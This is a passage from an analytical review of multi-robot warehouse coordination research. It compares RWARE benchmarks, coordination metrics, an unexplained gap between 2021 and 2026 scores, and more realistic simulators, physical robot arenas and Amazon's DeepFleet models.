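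The tests differ in who gets the new map and how much preparation they allow:

| Test | Who has the new layout | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| CREST | the central planner | the whole plan, in advance |
| D-RWARE | the layout generator and the training critic; robots see only nearby cells and pointers | training in similar layouts |
| Stress-relief layouts | the path planner | none needed |
| Shelf-Shift | nobody; robots see only adjacent cells | ten batches of fine-tuning |

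D-RWARE shows that a "known" layout can mean either that the robots have a map or that they have trained in the building. Its robots never receive a map, but they train in buildings designed around them. The team that met new random layouts throughout training delivered 28% fewer boxes than the team that trained in one random layout. It had to learn a single way of working that suited every layout, although spreading the same amount of practice over many layouts may explain part of the gap.

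Robots may score low after an unannounced change because they lack information about the new layout or because they can't use it. To separate the two causes, researchers could train a policy that takes a map as input, then test it in the changed warehouse with the new map and again with the old one. If it scores 14 with the new map and 8 with the old one, and a team trained in the new warehouse scores 19, then missing information accounts for 6 of the 11 points lost and poor use of the information accounts for the other 5. Standard RWARE policies have no map input, so this test would require training new ones.

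A test report should therefore state whether the controller gets the new map and how early. On the medium staging job, CREST with all its additions needs up to ten minutes for the shelf routes and about 41 minutes for the rest. An operator with two hours' notice could run it, but with 15 minutes' notice only the basic version would finish in time.

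## What delivery counts hide about coordination

A team may deliver fewer shelves after a layout change because its robots lack information about the new floor, but they may also be queuing in an aisle, leaving the work to one teammate or not moving at all. The delivery count could be the same in every case. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab of the University of Virginia propose measuring how a team works as well as how much it achieves. They did not change the shelf layout, but their measures could help explain the losses in studies that did. Their RWARE scores are far below those of the 2021 benchmark, for reasons that are only partly clear.

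### Four dimensions, six measures

Cardei and colleagues sort their measures into four dimensions. Interference covers agents that block one another or duplicate work. Joint completion is whether the agents' combined actions finish tasks. Division of labour is how evenly they share the useful work, and efficiency is what the work costs in wasted steps and delays. In RWARE, they measure these as follows:

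| Measure | Definition | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled-move rate | forward moves that left the robot in the same cell ÷ all attempted forward moves | interference |
| Deliveries | number of times any robot received a positive reward | joint completion |
| Throughput | deliveries ÷ steps in the episode | joint completion |
| Contribution spread | standard deviation of deliveries per robot ÷ their mean | division of labour |
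| Steps per delivery | steps in the episode ÷ deliveries | efficiency |
| Inactivity rate | "do nothing" actions ÷ (steps × robots) | efficiency |

Three of the six metrics (deliveries, throughput and steps per delivery) measure the same thing. Every RWARE episode lasts 500 steps, so the number of deliveries, which equals the return, determines the other two. Only the cancelled-move rate, the inactivity rate and the contribution spread add information beyond the delivery count.

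The program counts rewards, not shelves, so it works only with the standard reward. Lee and colleagues rewarded both robots when a shelf was delivered and again when it was returned, so the program would log four deliveries for every shelf.

### Equal returns, unequal coordination

Most of the evidence comes from a simulator that Cardei and colleagues built, the Spatial Task Allocation Testbed (STAT). Agents on a grid choose tasks, travel to them and carry them out. If several agents choose the same task at once, the nearest one keeps it and the others lose a step. When three of five agents pick the same task, that counts as one assignment conflict and two forced idle agents. Agents can't collide and they observe everything, so the main way they fail to coordinate is by choosing the same task.

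Up to nine methods were trained in each of nine settings, and every pair of methods within a setting was compared, for a total of 276 comparisons. In 121 of them, the two methods' returns were within 1% of each other. Of those pairs, 31 differed at least twofold in conflicts and 38 differed at least twofold in forced idleness.

With five agents and 50 tasks on the largest grid, MAA2C and IQL had returns of 2,672 and 2,675, and both completed 0.189 tasks per step. But IQL's agents had almost four times as many conflicts per decision and lost more than six times as many turns. This barely affected the return because each agent spent about 26 steps on a task, and losing a conflict delayed it by only one step.

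In seven of the nine settings, MAPPO and IPPO have identical results to the last printed digit, probably because a centralised critic has no extra information when every agent already observes everything. Comparing another method with both in those settings therefore gives the same result twice. In STAT, the measure for division of labour, which counts the different tasks that agents take on, adds little to the throughput results because its reported values are almost exactly throughput divided by the number of agents.

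An experiment that changed only the rewards is stronger evidence that coordination can improve without a visible effect on the return. Cardei and colleagues retrained three methods with a penalty for agents that lost a conflict. The conflict rate fell by 22% for FDQN (a centralised form of Q-learning), 12% for QMIX and 4% for IQL, while the return changed by less than 0.4% in each case.

Poor coordination should do more harm in a warehouse, where a loaded robot stuck behind another in a one-cell aisle can lose many steps, leaving less time for deliveries. The return in RWARE is therefore likely to fall when coordination gets worse, but it doesn't show what went wrong.

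### Robots that never got in the way

Cardei and colleagues trained MAPPO and IPPO for 40 million steps on the same three RWARE tasks as the 2021 benchmark, with five seeds each. These are the results for four robots on Small:

| Measure | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries per episode | 0.120 | 2.708 |
| Cancelled-move rate | 0.0016 | 0.0227 |
| Inactivity rate | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Steps per delivery, as logged | 42.3 | 131.9 |
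| Contribution spread | 0.150 | 0.280 |

MAPPO's robots delivered roughly one shelf every eight episodes, although they coordinated far better than IPPO's if judged by interference alone. About one in 625 of their forward moves failed, compared with one in 44 for IPPO.

A robot that stays in an empty corner is never blocked, but robots making deliveries meet in the aisles and at the goal cells, so some interference is normal.

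The last two measures also give perfect scores to a team that delivers no shelves, because the program records zero steps per delivery (perfect efficiency) and zero spread (perfect fairness). That is why MAPPO appears to need a third as many steps per delivery as IPPO. Dividing 500 steps by the average number of deliveries gives about 4,200 steps for MAPPO and 185 for IPPO. Cardei and colleagues acknowledge the zero rule and advise reading the figure together with the delivery count.

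Inactivity seems to explain MAPPO's failure in only one of its five runs. The inactivity rate averaged 0.190, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.525. Because the rates can't be negative, the interval can be this wide only if nearly all the inactivity comes from a single run, in which the robots did nothing about 95% of the time. In the other four runs, they almost never chose to do nothing.

The robots in those four runs were therefore active and rarely blocked, but almost useless. They may have been turning on the spot, which counts as neither inactivity nor a cancelled move. They may also have been driving into the outer wall, which would go uncounted because the program ignores a failed move if the target is the robot's own cell. Another measure, such as the number of different cells each robot visits, would help to tell these apart.

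### The gap between the 2021 and 2026 scores

The 2026 figures are hard to reconcile with those of Papoudakis and colleagues, who used the same training code, the same number of training steps and the same default number of requests:

| Task | MAPPO, 2021 | MAPPO, 2026 | IPPO, 2021 | IPPO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, 2 robots | 21.16 | 3.40 | 20.22 | 2.72 |
| Tiny, 4 robots | 49.42 | 4.70 | 31.82 | 18.53 |
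| Small, 4 robots | 27.00 | 0.12 | 19.78 | 2.71 |

MAPPO's score on Small is 1/225 of its 2021 score, and IPPO's is about one-seventh of its 2021 score. The two methods have also switched order on both tasks with four robots.

Part of the gap arises because Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) scored each method by the best of 41 tests during training. But they also report the average over all 41 tests, including the early ones when the robots could do almost nothing. On Small, that average is 7.06 for MAPPO and 3.64 for IPPO. Choosing the best test could explain much of IPPO's gap on Small, but not MAPPO's.

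The simulator's version is an unlikely cause. The 2026 study used version 2, whose release notes on SourceForge (2024) list only two changes, neither of which affects the rules of the warehouse. One makes the choice of new requests repeatable for a given seed, and the other moves the simulator to Gymnasium, a newer standard interface. Gymnasium reports separately whether an episode has finished or has run out of time, and a training program that treated the two as the same could train the critic on wrong values. There is no sign of this in the notes.

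Reward handling is also an unlikely explanation. Agents Lab, which maintains the training code, explains in *EPyMARL 2.0* that the program still adds up the robots' rewards by default, to match the original version. Cardei and colleagues chose the same setting.

The training settings are a better candidate. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned theirs on an RWARE task, whereas Cardei and colleagues used the standard settings in the training code as a starting point and did not tune them for each simulator. One set of values is unlikely to suit every task. In the 2021 search, MAPPO's best settings for RWARE differed from those for a set of simple movement games in network size, exploration bonus, reward rescaling and the number of steps used to estimate a return.

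Even so, the standard settings may not be the whole explanation. The larger 2025 benchmark also used default values, and its MAPPO teams scored 4.14 on Small, about 34 times the 2026 score. Those teams had only two requested shelves at a time instead of four, which should have made the task harder.

The two studies also tested their robots differently. In 2021, robots drew each action at random according to the policy's probabilities, as they had during training. In 2026, they followed a deterministic rule, which for these methods normally means always taking the most probable action. This can leave a robot turning in place. Suppose that in some cell, whichever way the robot faces, its policy gives turning left a probability of 40% and every other action less. Under the deterministic rule, the robot turns left until something in its view changes, possibly for the rest of the episode. If it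 drew its actions at random, the chance of eight left turns in a row would be less than one in a thousand.

Spinning would fit the four MAPPO runs, which had hardly any blocked moves, inactivity or deliveries, but it would not explain why IPPO did better under the same test rule. A policy that had learned very little could also produce these results. Anyone with the trained policies could check by rerunning them and randomly sampling their actions. At the speed measured in 2021, simulating 100 episodes on Small takes about 40 seconds, plus the time the networks need to choose actions.

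Until someone does this, the settings and the deterministic rule are the most likely causes, but nobody knows how much each contributed. So the 2026 study's ranking of MAPPO and IPPO is weak evidence about the two methods in general. The finding that robots can interfere little with each other while doing almost no work doesn't depend on that ranking.

### A common problem in published results

Such mismatches are not unusual. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues examined 75 papers from 2016 to 2022 and found that published scores for QMIX on the same StarCraft map varied widely. Game version and training length accounted for some of the variation, but scores still differed between papers that matched on both and on every other detail they reported.

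A third of the papers gave no proper measure of uncertainty, and many left out how often the researchers tested their agents or how many test episodes they ran. The choice of tasks can also change the result. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed an earlier comparison in which QMIX beat VDN over 14 maps. When they used a selection of six of those maps, a typical number for a paper, the difference disappeared.

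By these standards, Cardei and colleagues report their work well. They give confidence intervals, state how they tested their policies and publish their code, which makes it possible to narrow down the causes of the mismatch.

### Diagnosing a drop after the layout changes

Suppose four robots deliver 20 shelves per episode, five each, and only 10 after someone changes the warehouse. At least five different problems could produce the same fall:

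| Problem | Deliveries | Cancelled moves | Inactivity | Contribution spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every trip takes twice as long | 10 | similar | similar | 0 |
| Queues double the time per trip | 10 | much higher | similar | 0 |
| Two robots stop and wait | 10 | similar or lower | about 50% | 1 |
| Two robots spin on the spot | 10 | similar or lower | similar | 1 |
| Robots take every second shelf to an old goal cell | 10 | similar | similar | 0 |

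The delivery count is the same in every row, so nobody can infer the cause from it. The cancelled-move rate would point to queues. The contribution spread would show that two robots had stopped contributing, and the inactivity rate would show whether those robots were waiting or doing something else.

The first and last rows look alike on all the measures, although one is a harder warehouse and the other a failure to adapt. To tell them apart, researchers would also need to record how often a robot lifts a requested shelf. The team lifts about 10 requested shelves if trips take twice as long, but about 20 if it takes half of those shelves to the wrong place.

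The most useful figure to add would be the number of loaded trips to each goal cell, old and new, after a cell moves or a new one opens. On Goal-Shift, this would show whether the robots used the extra goal cells at all, which isn't clear from the scores Lee and colleagues report.

The cancelled-move rate includes both moves blocked by another robot and moves in which a loaded robot runs into a standing shelf, so the two need to be counted separately after shelves move. Blocking by other robots suggests congestion, while running into shelves suggests that the robot is steering by the old layout, as could easily happen on Shelf-Shift.

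STAT offers some evidence that such measures can distinguish a larger floor from a more crowded one. When Cardei and colleagues doubled the length and width of the grid for five agents with 25 tasks, MAPPO's throughput fell from 0.330 to 0.174 tasks per step, while conflicts per decision fell from 0.127 to 0.089. When they then increased the number of agents to nine on the larger grid, conflicts doubled.

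In a changed warehouse, the measures would be most informative when compared with those of a reference team trained there. Suppose the transferred team cancels three times as many moves as before. If the reference team cancels just as many, the new layout is probably crowded for any team. If the reference team cancels far fewer, the transferred team's habits are the more likely cause.

This comparison would still not prove the cause, and Cardei and colleagues warn against reading most of their own comparisons as causal. To test whether traffic caused a drop in deliveries, researchers could run one robot alone on the old floor and the new one, with the same request list. If its deliveries fall by the same proportion as the team's, traffic is probably not the main reason.

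## What grid simulators leave out: motion, delays, orders and people

An RWARE robot moves one cell or turns in a single step, then stops instantly. Its coordinates are always exact. All the robots move at the same moment, commands never arrive late, requests come at random, nothing breaks down, and nobody walks across the floor. Several research groups have built tests that drop one or more of these simplifications. Few of them ran the same methods with and without the simplification, so few can show whether the method that does best on the grid also does best in a more realistic test.

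### Robots that need time to stop

In *Lifelong Scalable Multi-Agent Realistic Testbed and A Comprehensive Study on Design Choices* (2026), Yan, Zhang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Symbotic describe LSMART, a lifelong path finding simulator that models physical limits on robots' motion. Its robots have a top speed of 2 metres per second, accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and turn at 45 degrees per second, on a floor of one-metre cells.

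At that rate a quarter turn takes two seconds, long enough to drive four cells at full speed. These three routes each take ten steps in RWARE, but the limits in LSMART separate them widely:

| Route | RWARE steps | Time with LSMART's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Ten cells in a straight line | 10 | 6.0 s |
| Eight cells with two corners (stretches of 3, 2 and 3 cells) | 10 | 11.0 s |
| Ten cells in a straight line, with a full stop after each | 10 | 14.1 s |

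A grid therefore understates the time that corners and stops take. A robot that has to brake from full speed and start again loses about a second on top of the time it spends waiting. Compared with an open layout, a crowded one with many corners would probably score better in RWARE than with real robots.

Most path planners assume that robots move from cell to cell and turn instantly. LSMART can still carry out such plans safely because it records the order in which robots should pass through each shared cell. A robot enters only after the robot before it in that order has left, so a late robot delays others but doesn't hit them. CREST uses the same kind of constraint for shelves.

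Yan and colleagues compared planners that account for turning with planners that ignore it. When both kinds found plans, those that accounted for turning had higher throughput, but they needed more computing and began to run out of time with smaller fleets. Finding the best possible plan mattered less, since a slow optimal planner and a quick approximate one had similar throughput on problems both could solve.

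### Planning while the robots keep driving

A grid simulator can hold every robot still while the planner computes. In LSMART the robots carry on, and planning becomes a loop:

1. The program decides that it is time to replan, either at a fixed interval or because a robot is about to run out of instructions.
2. It estimates where every robot will be when the new plan is ready.
3. The planner searches for paths from those estimated positions.
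4. If it finds none in time, a fallback rule takes over.
5. The robots receive their new instructions over a network and add them to their queues.

The estimate in the second step causes much of the trouble. At top speed a robot crosses a cell in half a second, so a planner with a ten-second limit has to commit each robot to up to 20 actions before it starts planning. Robots never run exactly to schedule, so the plan starts from slightly wrong positions, and replanning more often did not reliably help. Yan and colleagues suggest that frequent replanning can even let timing errors build up.

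The experiments covered six maps and up to 2,000 robots, with ten 600-second simulations for each fleet size. Replanning every second and looking only one second ahead worked best with few robots, but replanning less often and looking further ahead worked better with many. An earlier study had favoured short planning horizons, but it used only 50 robots. An operator who tunes the planner for a small fleet and then adds robots could end up with the wrong settings.

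The best fallback rule also depended on the map. On a floor with scattered obstacles, it was best to keep the failed plan and add waits until no robots collided, much as the repair procedure does in the Symbotic study. On a floor of rooms joined by narrow doorways, those extra waits caused jams, and it was better to discard the plan and use PIBT, which plans one step at a time.

Since Yan and colleagues did not repeat these runs with idealised motion, they can't say which rankings the physical limits changed. All their planners are hand-written, so the results don't show whether learned policies cope better or worse with late robots. Their runs still used random destinations.

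### Orders that arrive in waves, and robots that fail

Real orders concentrate on popular products and surge during promotions. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents WareRover, a simulator that includes such patterns, along with robots of different sizes and random breakdowns. At every step, WareRover's scheduler decides which robot should fetch which item, using the same live information about the floor as the path planner.

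Their main results cover the simplest pattern, in which all the orders arrive at once. With identical robots, the floor has 20 × 15 cells, 32 shelves, eight receiving areas and nine robots. Xu and colleagues compared A* and conflict-based search (CBS) with DHC, a learned policy whose robots exchange messages with their neighbours. They ran each combination 100 times. The table shows throughput:

| Conditions | A* | CBS | DHC (learned) |
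|---|---|---|---|
| Identical robots, random dispatch | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Identical robots, scheduled orders | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Mixed robot sizes, scheduled orders | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Breakdowns, scheduled orders | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

Replacing random dispatch with the scheduler raised throughput by 57% to 64%, depending on the path finder. Changing the path finder changed throughput by at most 9% when the robots were identical. On this small floor, assigning tasks to robots mattered far more than planning their routes. Path-finding studies with random destinations, including the one on the Symbotic floor, can't measure the effect of task assignment.

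The three methods rank in the same order by throughput in every row, with a tie in the first. But when some robots and loads took up two cells by two, DHC fell from a close third to less than a quarter of the others' throughput, and it completed only 72.9% of those runs successfully. Xu and colleagues do not say whether they retrained DHC for the larger robots, so it may handle size badly or may only have done poorly because it had not been trained on larger robots.

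In the breakdown test, a working robot fails with a probability of 1%, stands still for 40 steps and then recovers. If the 1% applies at every step, a robot works for 100 steps on average between failures, and about 29% of the fleet is stopped at any time. A* lost 26% of its throughput and CBS lost 28%, roughly what the stopped robots would account for. DHC lost 39%, which suggests that it also handled the cells blocked by stopped robots worse.

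Breakdowns also changed the ranking by computing time. CBS was the fastest of the three with identical robots and scheduled orders but the slowest with breakdowns, which made it take about 46 times as long. A* took about four times as long. If robots had to keep driving during the computation, as they do in LSMART, this delay could easily cancel CBS's lead of 0.01.

When a robot fails, WareRover also closes a corridor to the other robots so that a person can reach the failed one. This is a small, temporary layout change, like the area that Kiva's staff blocked off for the electrician. WareRover's planners receive the new map at once.

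### Pickers who have to meet the robots

RWARE leaves out the person who takes the item off the shelf. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers* (Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues, 2022; final version 2024) adds pickers to the problem. The team came from the University of Edinburgh and the warehouse-automation company Dematic, and included several of the people behind RWARE.

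They used two simulators. In Dematic's own simulator, human pickers walk the aisles and load items onto vehicles, and each vehicle collects a whole order before driving to the delivery station. The second, TA-RWARE, is an open-source extension of RWARE. Its pickers are robots that lift containers onto vehicles, and the human at the delivery point is not simulated.

In both simulators, a picker and a vehicle must be in the same place before any goods can move, so robots need to do more than avoid each other. The policies choose each worker's next destination, and A* finds the route. Every worker receives the current position and destination of all the others. Unlike in RWARE, workers do not have to search for shelves, but the policies have to assign tasks.

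Learning to choose among more than a thousand storage locations is hard, so Krnjaic and colleagues added a manager, a learned policy that assigns each worker to a zone such as an aisle. The worker's own policy then picks a location in that zone. The table gives order lines per hour (an order line is one product on an order), averaged over the last 50 training episodes. The first four columns come from Dematic's simulator. A "Split" warehouse has two halves joined by a passage, for example one half for ordinary goods and the other for frozen goods.

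| Method | Small | Medium | Large | Split | TA-RWARE, small | TA-RWARE, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles follow a picker | 901 | 1,098 | 1,230 | 568 | – | – |
| Pickers stay in their zones | 784 | 982 | 1,124 | 677 | – | – |
| Nearest vehicle takes the task | – | – | – | – | 52.7 | 67.1 |
| Independent learning | 1,053 | 1,206 | 1,264 | 733 | 65.2 | 80.4 |
| Independent learning with a manager | 1,026 | 1,232 | 1,354 | 794 | 66.7 | 86.0 |

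Which of Dematic's two rules for picking with human workers did better depended on the warehouse. Having vehicles follow a picker was 9% to 15% better in the first three warehouses, but zoned pickers did 19% better in the split one. Learning with a manager beat the better rule by 10% to 17% in Dematic's simulator, and beat the only rule in TA-RWARE by 27% to 28%. The manager did not help in the smallest warehouse, where independent learning did slightly better.

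Krnjaic and colleagues present this as an advantage of learning, since engineers have to rework hand-written rules for each site. In their experiments, training produced a good policy for each of six warehouses. They didn't test whether a team trained in one warehouse could work in another, so it's unclear how often an operator would have to repeat the 10,000 training episodes.

The simulated humans are also unusually compliant, because a policy sends each one to a location and a route finder takes them there. The reward counts picks and penalises time, so a plan that makes people walk much further incurs no extra penalty if it is no slower. Krnjaic and colleagues leave travel distance and employee welfare to future work.

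### Small robots in a real arena

The Robotarium at Georgia Tech lets researchers anywhere upload a program and run it on up to 20 small wheeled robots. The arena measures 12 by 14 feet and has eight motion-capture cameras. The robots take time to move, turn and stop, and no two runs are identical.

Torbati, Lohiya and colleagues (2023), in *MARBLER*, trained teams in simulation and then ran the best one for each algorithm in the arena. Their warehouse task has six robots that collect loads from coloured zones on the right and take them to matching zones on the left. There are no shelves and no aisles. These are the average rewards over 100 simulated episodes and ten physical ones:

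| Algorithm | Simulation | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 36.6 | 35.1 |
| VDN | 28.7 | 26.2 |
| QMIX | 27.4 | 26.9 |
| QMIX, a separate network for each robot | 1.8 | −3.2 |

The three competent teams lost between 2% and 9%. VDN and QMIX swapped ranks, but the difference between them is small enough to be due to chance.

Safety transferred less well. The team with separate networks drove out of the arena in 5% of simulated episodes and 20% of physical ones, which ended the episode with a penalty each time. In a different task, where robots hunt for prey, Torbati and colleagues loosened the collision-avoidance software to the Robotarium's default settings. The robots then collided in three of ten physical episodes and in none of 100 simulated ones. A simulator that predicts the average score well can therefore still fail to predict collisions.

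*JaxRobotarium* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later Georgia Tech platform, includes a task much closer to RWARE. The arena holds three robots, six shelves and a delivery zone, and a loaded robot can't drive through other shelves. Each robot receives the positions of its teammates and all the shelves, along with the list of requests, so it doesn't have to search. The robot's policy chooses a point to drive to, and separate software turns this into wheel speeds and adjusts them to prevent collisions.

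For each algorithm, they trained five policies in simulation, tested each for 100 episodes, and then took the best one to the arena. The table shows deliveries per 100-step episode. The last two columns give averages of five runs, with standard errors.

| Algorithm | Simulation, all five policies | Simulation, best policy | Physical robots, best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PQN | 5.9 | 1.0 ± 0.67 | 0.8 ± 0.31 |
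| QMIX | 3.6 | 0.8 ± 0.54 | 6.2 ± 2.68 |
| IPPO | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| MAPPO | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

PQN is a form of Q-learning that collects experience from many simulators at once instead of storing old experience. It performed best in simulation, but QMIX delivered almost eight times as many shelves on physical robots. Jain and colleagues explain that small differences in position can grow in this task until the physical run no longer resembles the simulated one. For instance, a robot that arrives a moment late may find that a teammate has already taken the shelf.

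A simpler possibility is that the change in ranking is due to luck as much as to hardware. The best PQN policy averaged one delivery in its five simulated runs, although the five PQN policies together had averaged 5.9 over hundreds of episodes. Scores in this task must therefore depend heavily on the starting positions, and five runs are too few to average that out. QMIX's 6.2 is within one standard error of its 3.6 from the larger simulated test.

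In Jain and colleagues' version of the coloured-zone task, with four robots, QMIX made the most deliveries both in simulation (2.2) and on hardware (1.8). PQN made 1.2 in simulation and 1.6 on hardware. MAPPO, which did best on Torbati and colleagues' version, delivered nothing in either setting. This is probably due to shorter training rather than anything about the robots, since Jain and colleagues trained MAPPO for three million steps and Torbati and colleagues for 25 million.

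Training with noise may help policies transfer from simulation to hardware. Jain and colleagues added random errors to the robots' actions during training in a game of tag. With this change, robots trained with PQN went from 3.0 to 6.7 tags in simulation and from 1.6 to 4.7 on hardware. The group did not report the same test on the shelf task.

Both platforms use robots too small to carry a real shelf. The largest team had six robots, or three when there were shelves on the floor, so the trials can't show how queues form. The arena also largely keeps the simulators' assumption of exact positions, because its cameras track the robots, whereas a warehouse robot has to work out its own position.

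*Sequence Pathfinder for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery in the Warehouse* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes photographs of shelves and robots in a mock-up warehouse, but reports throughput only from simulations of 32 to 512 robots, which move in four directions without turning. It does not give the number of physical robots or compare the mock-up with the simulator.

Zhao and colleagues tested their system, SePar, in simulation on both the warehouses used for training and new ones. SePar learns partly by imitating a planner and lets each robot's choice depend on those already made, as in Oryx. On the two training warehouses, with more than 128 robots, it reached 50% to 90% of the throughput of LaCAM2, a fast search-based planner. Two other learned methods reached only 7% to 15% of SePar's throughput. On three larger warehouses, without retraining, SePar beat the other learned method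 tested there but remained well behind the planner. It did poorly on the warehouse whose layout differed most from the rest.

### People in the way, and buildings no robot has seen

A robot moving among people needs a safe path as well as a short one. *IndustryNav* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates 24 warehouses in the Unity game engine, with moving workers, forklifts and other vehicles. It tests one robot at a time, so it does not cover teamwork. The robot receives the coordinates of its goal and succeeds if it stops within two metres of them.

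The experiment most relevant to layout changes compares how policies handle new routes in familiar and unfamiliar warehouses. Li and colleagues trained one kind of policy with PPO and another with DAgger, which learns by copying a planner that has the full map. They trained one version of each on warehouses 1 to 18 and another on all 24, then tested every policy on the same 24 routes in warehouses 19 to 24. None of those routes appeared in training, so the policies trained on all 24 warehouses had seen the buildings but not the routes.

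| Policy | Warehouses in training | Routes completed | Blocked forward moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1–24, test buildings included | 16 of 24 (67%) | 19.0% |
| PPO | 1–18, test buildings unseen | 10 of 24 (42%) | 25.5% |
| DAgger | 1–24, test buildings included | 11 of 24 (46%) | 16.1% |
| DAgger | 1–18, test buildings unseen | 6 of 24 (25%) | 29.6% |

PPO's success rate was 25 percentage points higher on new routes in familiar buildings than in unfamiliar buildings, and DAgger's was 21 points higher. The policies also bumped into things more often in the unfamiliar buildings. RWARE's standard test is the easier kind of test, since its warehouse never changes.

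This is a cleaner test of layout than InstaDeep's, in which every held-out task also had a larger team, but it is still small. For PPO, the difference is six routes out of 24, a little under two standard errors. Li and colleagues call the results descriptive and say they would need matched training budgets and repeated runs to isolate the effect of a familiar building.

Moving people and vehicles affected safety more than success. A* with a full map reached every goal with or without them, but its share of blocked moves rose from 3.0% to 5.5%. PPO's success rate fell only from 76.0% to 73.6%. This test counts a blocked move as a collision and lets the robot carry on, whereas in a real aisle one collision with a person would end the trip.

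Li and colleagues also tested general-purpose vision-language models that had not been trained in the warehouses. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 59% of the routes using its camera view and a memory of its last five steps, and 81% when it also received an overhead map. Some failures in an unfamiliar building are therefore due to missing information that an operator could supply. Li and colleagues left the map out by default because a current one may be hard to obtain in a working warehouse.

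### What operators publish

Amazon's DeepFleet models are the closest thing to public evidence on learned coordination in an operating fleet. Amazon trained these forecasting models on records from its own warehouses, where robots don't take turns or move in step, and scored their forecasts of the next 60 seconds.

| Model | Parameters | Unit of prediction | Error in congestion delay |
|---|---|---|---|
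| Robot-centric | 97 million | each robot and its surroundings | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | each robot, with the whole floor as context | 9.6% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | the floor as a network of locations | 14.2% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | the whole floor as a picture | 186.6% |

The image model is the closest to a grid simulator because it treats each cell as a pixel and moves every robot at the same moment. Its predicted robots made large jumps from one second to the next. The robot-centric model updates each robot when something happens to it, and its view covers the 30 nearest robots and 100 nearest floor locations, far more than the nine cells an RWARE robot sees. *DeepFleet* concludes that local views and separate updates for each robot are the most promising design. The models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap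 in their results comes from treating the floor as a synchronised grid.

The robot-centric model learns by copying the recorded actions of a fleet directed by existing software, so on its own it would at best reproduce the traffic that software produced. The August 2025 paper presents congestion forecasting, adaptive routing and rescheduling as applications to build on the models.

A month earlier, Amazon had announced that DeepFleet would coordinate its robots and improve their travel time by 10%. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported this figure as an estimate. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, repeats the figure on a page that describes DeepFleet as coordinating thousands of robots.

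A 10% cut in travel time would be substantial if it came only from reducing congestion. For a trip that takes 100 seconds in traffic and 80 on an empty floor, it would remove half the congestion delay. If robots lose less than 10% of their travel time to congestion, some of the cut would have to come from shorter trips. Deliveries would also rise by less than the travel figure suggests if robots still waited as long at the stations, because travel is only part of their working day.

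Amazon does not appear to have disclosed what baseline it used for the 10% gain, whether it measured the gain in working warehouses or in simulation, or how many buildings the figure covers. It also has not reported how often learned coordination leads to deadlocks, or what happens to the gain after staff move the storage zones or open a new station. The other companies disclose even less about live operation. The results from Symbotic, KNAPP and Dematic described here all come from simulators.

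Without revealing much about its software, Amazon could show whether the gain from learned coordination persists when a layout changes. It runs hundreds of buildings and presumably alters some of them every year, so it could compare robot travel times before and after those changes, on floors with and without learned coordination.
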